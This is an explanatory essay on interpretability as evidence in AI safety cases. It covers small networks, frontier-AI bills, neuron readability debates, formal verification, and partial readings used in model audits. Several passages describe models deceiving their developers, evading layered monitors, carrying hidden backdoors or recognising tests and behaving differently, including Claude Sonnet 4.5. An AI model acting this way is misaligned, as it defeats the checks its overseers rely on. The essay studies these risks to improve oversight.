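A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts from a main claim, breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around them. The format is useful here because it separates the claims that reading a network can establish from those that need other evidence.

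A hypothetical warehouse cart travels at up to 2 metres per second. Its motor can increase its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and its brakes can reduce it by 1. A controller decides ten times a second whether to brake. The main claim is that the cart will not hit a stationary obstacle.

At speed v, the cart needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is never more than v metres at these speeds. The engineers add an allowance for what the cart can do before the next decision, plus a margin, and arrive at this specification:

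brake whenever the distance d is less than 1.2v + 0.2

Training produces a network with one neuron, ReLU(1.3v − d + 0.25), and the cart brakes whenever its output is above zero. That happens whenever d is less than 1.3v + 0.25. Since v is never negative, this threshold is always higher than the one in the specification, so the network brakes every time it should. The safety case could then look like this:

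| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A cart that follows the specification will not hit a still obstacle | A proof based on how the cart moves |
| The network follows the specification at every speed and distance | The reading of its weights |
| The cart's computer runs the network correctly | Tests and an analysis of rounding errors |
| The sensor never overstates the distance by more than 5 cm | Measurements |
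| The brakes work as assumed with a full load on a wet floor | Track tests |
| Nothing moves into the cart's path | Barriers and site rules |

The reading proves the second claim. Engineers can also use it to work out how accurate the sensor must be. If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm, the cart brakes only when the true distance is less than 1.3v + 0.15, which is later than the specification allows at speeds below 0.5 metres per second. If the error is 5 cm, the threshold is 1.3v + 0.20, and the network still meets the specification at every speed.

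A verification program could prove the second claim without anyone reading the weights, and for a larger controller this would usually be the practical choice. But the program would check only that the cart brakes when it must. A network that also braked hard in empty aisles and threw boxes off the cart would pass the same check. Someone who had read that network completely would know about the extra braking. Finding behavior that no requirement calls for is probably the best reason to put a complete reading into a safety case, and it is also why aviation engineers trace code back to requirements.

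The other five claims need the same evidence whether or not the network is interpretable. Interpretability could let developers skip some of the testing for the second claim, but they would still have to measure the sensor, test the brakes and control the site.

### The frontier-AI bills before Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would regulate the most capable AI models, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check developers' work.

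The announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention interpretability. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not mention it in its definitions or its rules for developers' safety frameworks, but leaves room for it because organisations seeking a licence to assess developers would propose their own technologies and methods. They could propose examining a model's internals, for example to look for deception aimed at escaping its developer's monitoring. The bill treats such deception as a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), and nobody has fully interpreted a network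 anywhere near that size.

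## Whether results on small networks carry over to large models

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while frontier models have many billions. No experiment has settled whether what works on such small networks will work on large models, so researchers argue from partial evidence. They also disagree about whether a safety check needs a complete explanation of a model, a useful partial one, or none at all.

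*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the Oxford-led survey of November 2026, asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The University of Oxford's announcement of the survey says that understanding a model does not solve AI safety on its own. The survey sorts the field into six research programmes and recommends none of them for every purpose. It judges an explanation by how accurate, complete, consistent, testable and easy to understand it is. Two of the programmes, which it calls ambitious and pragmatic, differ mainly over how complete an explanation has to be.

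### The case for reading the whole model

Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of sparse models, set out the ambitious position in 2025. Its supporters think partial understanding can't guarantee that more advanced models are safe, because it can't rule out hidden failures or deception. Reading the right 1% of a network can be enough to find a fault, but showing that there is no fault requires reading far more. If researchers explain 95% of a model's computation and find nothing dangerous, a mechanism for deceiving the developers could still be in the other 5%, and a rarely active mechanism is more likely than most to be there.

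According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Gao proposes to measure progress with loose tests and tighten them as methods improve. One test is whether people can predict a feature's behaviour from its description. Another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of a complete understanding.

ARC thinks ambitious researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex models and too much on partly understanding enormous ones. Because large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, ARC considers fully understanding AlgZoo's tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, and it does not think the field is close.

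One reason to hope that results on small networks will carry over to large ones is that some mechanisms appear in both. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Rita Moss" and later says "Rita", one attention head has already marked "Moss" as the word that followed "Rita". A second head uses that mark to find "Moss" and raise its score as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reported such heads in models of many sizes. It gave strong causal evidence for what the heads do in small models without neuron layers, but mostly correlational evidence in larger models.

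Networks trained only on modular addition learned different methods from one another, so a circuit found in a small network is best treated as a guess about a large one. Such a guess can still be useful. The long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's sparse model also caused errors in dense models whose circuits nobody had traced.

### The case for reading only what helps

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for the pragmatic approach in 2025. They think complete reverse engineering is progressing too slowly to be the main plan, and that researchers can do a lot of good without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes their central idea as working on proxy tasks, which let researchers use today's models to study problems like those they expect from future models. The auditing game in which teams searched a model for a planted objective is one such task. Researchers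 use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda also argued that no single method is likely to detect deception reliably. Interpretability would be one layer of defence among several, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring.

How much several layers of checks help depends on whether they fail together. If three independent checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, all three miss only 0.8%. But a model that can detect when people are examining it might behave well in the tests, write harmless reasoning for the monitor and keep its plans out of the part of the network that the third check covers. If the same models evade every check, the three together still miss 20%. Supporters of the ambitious approach can fairly say that they worry about this case. Supporters of the pragmatic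 approach reply that developers are deploying models now and nobody can offer a complete reading instead, since even the 432-parameter network is still unsolved.

Both sides could be wrong about what architecture allows. Designs such as sparse transformers change the model to reduce the need for reverse engineering, which the survey describes as blurring the two positions. It is unclear whether such designs can ever give complete understanding, and sparse training currently requires far too much computation for frontier models.

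### Do complex systems have short explanations?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the ambitious goal makes sense. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare large models to brains, the weather and other complex systems whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They would start from patterns spread across many neurons and work down, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules.

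A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A long book contains about one megabyte of text, so an explanation that fits in one book would have to be 200,000 times smaller than the model. Some networks can be compressed this much because they contain a simple algorithm written out in a wasteful way. But much of what a language model stores is separate facts about people, places and software, which can't all be derived from a short rule.

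This objection is strong against the hope that one person could understand a whole frontier model, but weaker against long explanations made of short pieces. Nobody remembers every line of a large program, yet engineers can look up and check any part. ARC goes further and expects an algorithm, rather than a person, to use its explanations.

A safety check does not always need a full explanation of the network. The proof about ARC's two-neuron network, for example, used only six signs. Even if a large model has no short explanation, there might still be a short argument that it has a particular property. But small unexplained effects can ruin a proof, as Gross and colleagues found.

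### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, challenges the belief that neurons in large models are too tangled to read. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for that belief, calls the argument a working hypothesis.

The old evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this as superposition, meaning that the network had run out of neurons and stored the car feature in the dog neurons to recover it later. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, so the car feature can't have been stored there for recovery. *Media Monitor* (2026),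 summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his explanation that the first neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99 to 100% are in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

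The strongest part of the argument is that changing the design removed the entanglement without adding neurons. That should not have happened if a shortage of neurons had caused it. But "easily interpretable" is a person's judgement, and an explanation that looks right for a neuron's strongest responses may not cover the rest.

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons gradually expanding what they detect during training. For example, one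 neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak a response must be for researchers to ignore it, and on what they count as a single concept. For example, a "Titanic" neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

The essay got an unusual amount of attention. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it. OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. However, *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers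 understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Testing the claim

Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because labeling each neuron does not explain what the network does with the neurons. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

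They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activity to zero at every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used a description to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate strong activity token by token. Putting the simulated values back repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
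- A model wrote new text from the description that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds plausible, and the last is especially good because it checks a new prediction. But the 95% is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about 16% of its flags would be right.

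In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) support Cammarata with a different kind of evidence. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

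None of this shows that the whole model is free of superposition, which may still occur in the channels that carry information between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, people could read the neurons but still struggle to trace the connections between them. Tigges and colleagues' definition of a neuron also excludes attention.

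### More neurons for every token

The most direct evidence on size comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai. Goodfire's 2.9% figure describes one model, so the group measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found how many of the most active neurons had to be kept at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

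Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose anyway. The table shows the same pattern in all four families of dense models. ("Dense" here means that the model is not divided into experts.)

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
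|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take a person 33 days without a break, at ten seconds per neuron. This is impractical for a person but not for an AI system. GPT-6 Astra has already interpreted small networks from their weights, and Goodfire's agents write descriptions without help. People would then have to check the AI system's work, and they could check a proof much more easily than a summary.

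The group also found that Goodfire's rule looks less selective when it covers the whole model. Tigges and colleagues had left out one expert that is active for every token. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons with that expert counted and about 8% without it. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. These results come from a first post by pseudonymous authors, but the measurement is simple and others can repeat it on the same open models. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's claim about 90% of poles.

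A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that tend to matter together. In one example, six neurons in six layers, along with four that are always on, largely preserved the model's prediction after the researchers removed all the other neurons in those layers. For many prompts, the search found no such small group, either because it missed one or because the computation involves many neurons.

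A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence about rare dangers. If a model has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose a hidden mechanism matters on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10. The average then rises by 0.00001, so nearly 6,000 such mechanisms could disappear before the total rise reached 2.9%. Someone looking for a backdoor therefore can't ignore weak or rarely needed neurons just because they barely affect the average.

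All these measurements come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on the laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to transfer.

### Having the large model write a small program

Another approach is to leave the large model unread and never deploy it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). In outline:

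1. Developers train a large model to do a task.
2. An AI system extracts what the model has learned and rewrites it as a program.
3. The AI system also writes a proof that the program meets a specification.
4. A simple, trusted checker goes through the proof. If it passes, developers deploy the program.

Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is extremely difficult, so developers don't need to trust or understand the AI system that wrote the program. A deceptive model could refuse to write a proof or write a bad one, but it couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker. Tegmark's group took a small step toward this approach with MIPS, the program that turns small recurrent networks into Python code.

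Take an invented insulin pump. The specification is that it must never give more than 10 units in any four hours. The large model produces this rule:

dose = the smaller of (requested dose) and (10 − units given in the past four hours)

The pump can't give more than 10 units in total, whatever the patient requests. If it has given 7 units and the patient requests 5, it gives 3. The proof of this limit takes a few lines and doesn't require knowing how the large model arrived at the rule.

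The problem is that a pump that never gives any insulin also meets the specification, and would kill the patient. Developers could add that blood sugar must return to a safe range within three hours, but proving this requires a mathematical model of how the patient's body responds to insulin, food and exercise. The proof would then hold only for patients whose bodies respond as the model predicts. Andrew Dickson argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of the physical world accurate and detailed enough for the strongest guarantees that proponents want.

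The problem is worse for a general assistant. The rule "Never help anyone to make a weapon" is clear enough to a person, but no one can turn it into a condition on strings of text that a checker could use, because the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner.

Proponents can reply that narrow guarantees are still valuable, and this seems right. A proof that a program can't exceed a dose, open a network connection or read a protected file holds no matter how clever the program's author was. Such guarantees suit tasks like control, encryption and file handling, where engineers already know how to write specifications. But people often want a large model because they can't write down what it does, and a small program can only replace the model if it can do the same things. The evidence so far is discouraging for broad knowledge, since the readable tables of science facts did much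 worse on school questions than a small trained language model.

### What partial readings have contributed to safety checks

For now, developers who use interpretability on large models read small parts of them for a particular purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how useful single neurons are for this. Neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple search were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, partly by comparing each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning.

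The most useful result for a reviewer concerns "unlearning", in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. They usually test this by asking the model questions on the subject and checking whether its score falls. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A reviewer who looked only at the scores could approve a model even though someone might later recover the knowledge. The researchers didn't need to understand the whole network to find the problem, because they knew what they were looking for and could compare the model with its earlier version.

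Anthropic used a partial reading in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence about behaviour in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers found a pattern of activity linked to this recognition and suppressed it. The usual way to do this is to subtract a fixed list of numbers v from the model's activity h:

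new h = h − αv

where α sets the strength. The researchers then ran the tests again.

Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests after this change. The rates were still similar to or lower than those of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic released the model. The experiment made the case for release more informative, because misbehaviour far above the level of earlier models would have given Anthropic reason to think that the good test results came mostly from the model recognising that it was being tested.

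The experiment doesn't prove that the model is safe. Suppressing one pattern may leave the model with other ways of recognising a test, and it may also disturb the model enough to cause misbehaviour unrelated to testing. Researchers can check for this disturbance by subtracting random patterns of the same strength, but they have no equally simple way to check whether the model can still recognise a test. To rule that out, they would need to know every way it can do so, which a partial reading of the model doesn't reveal.
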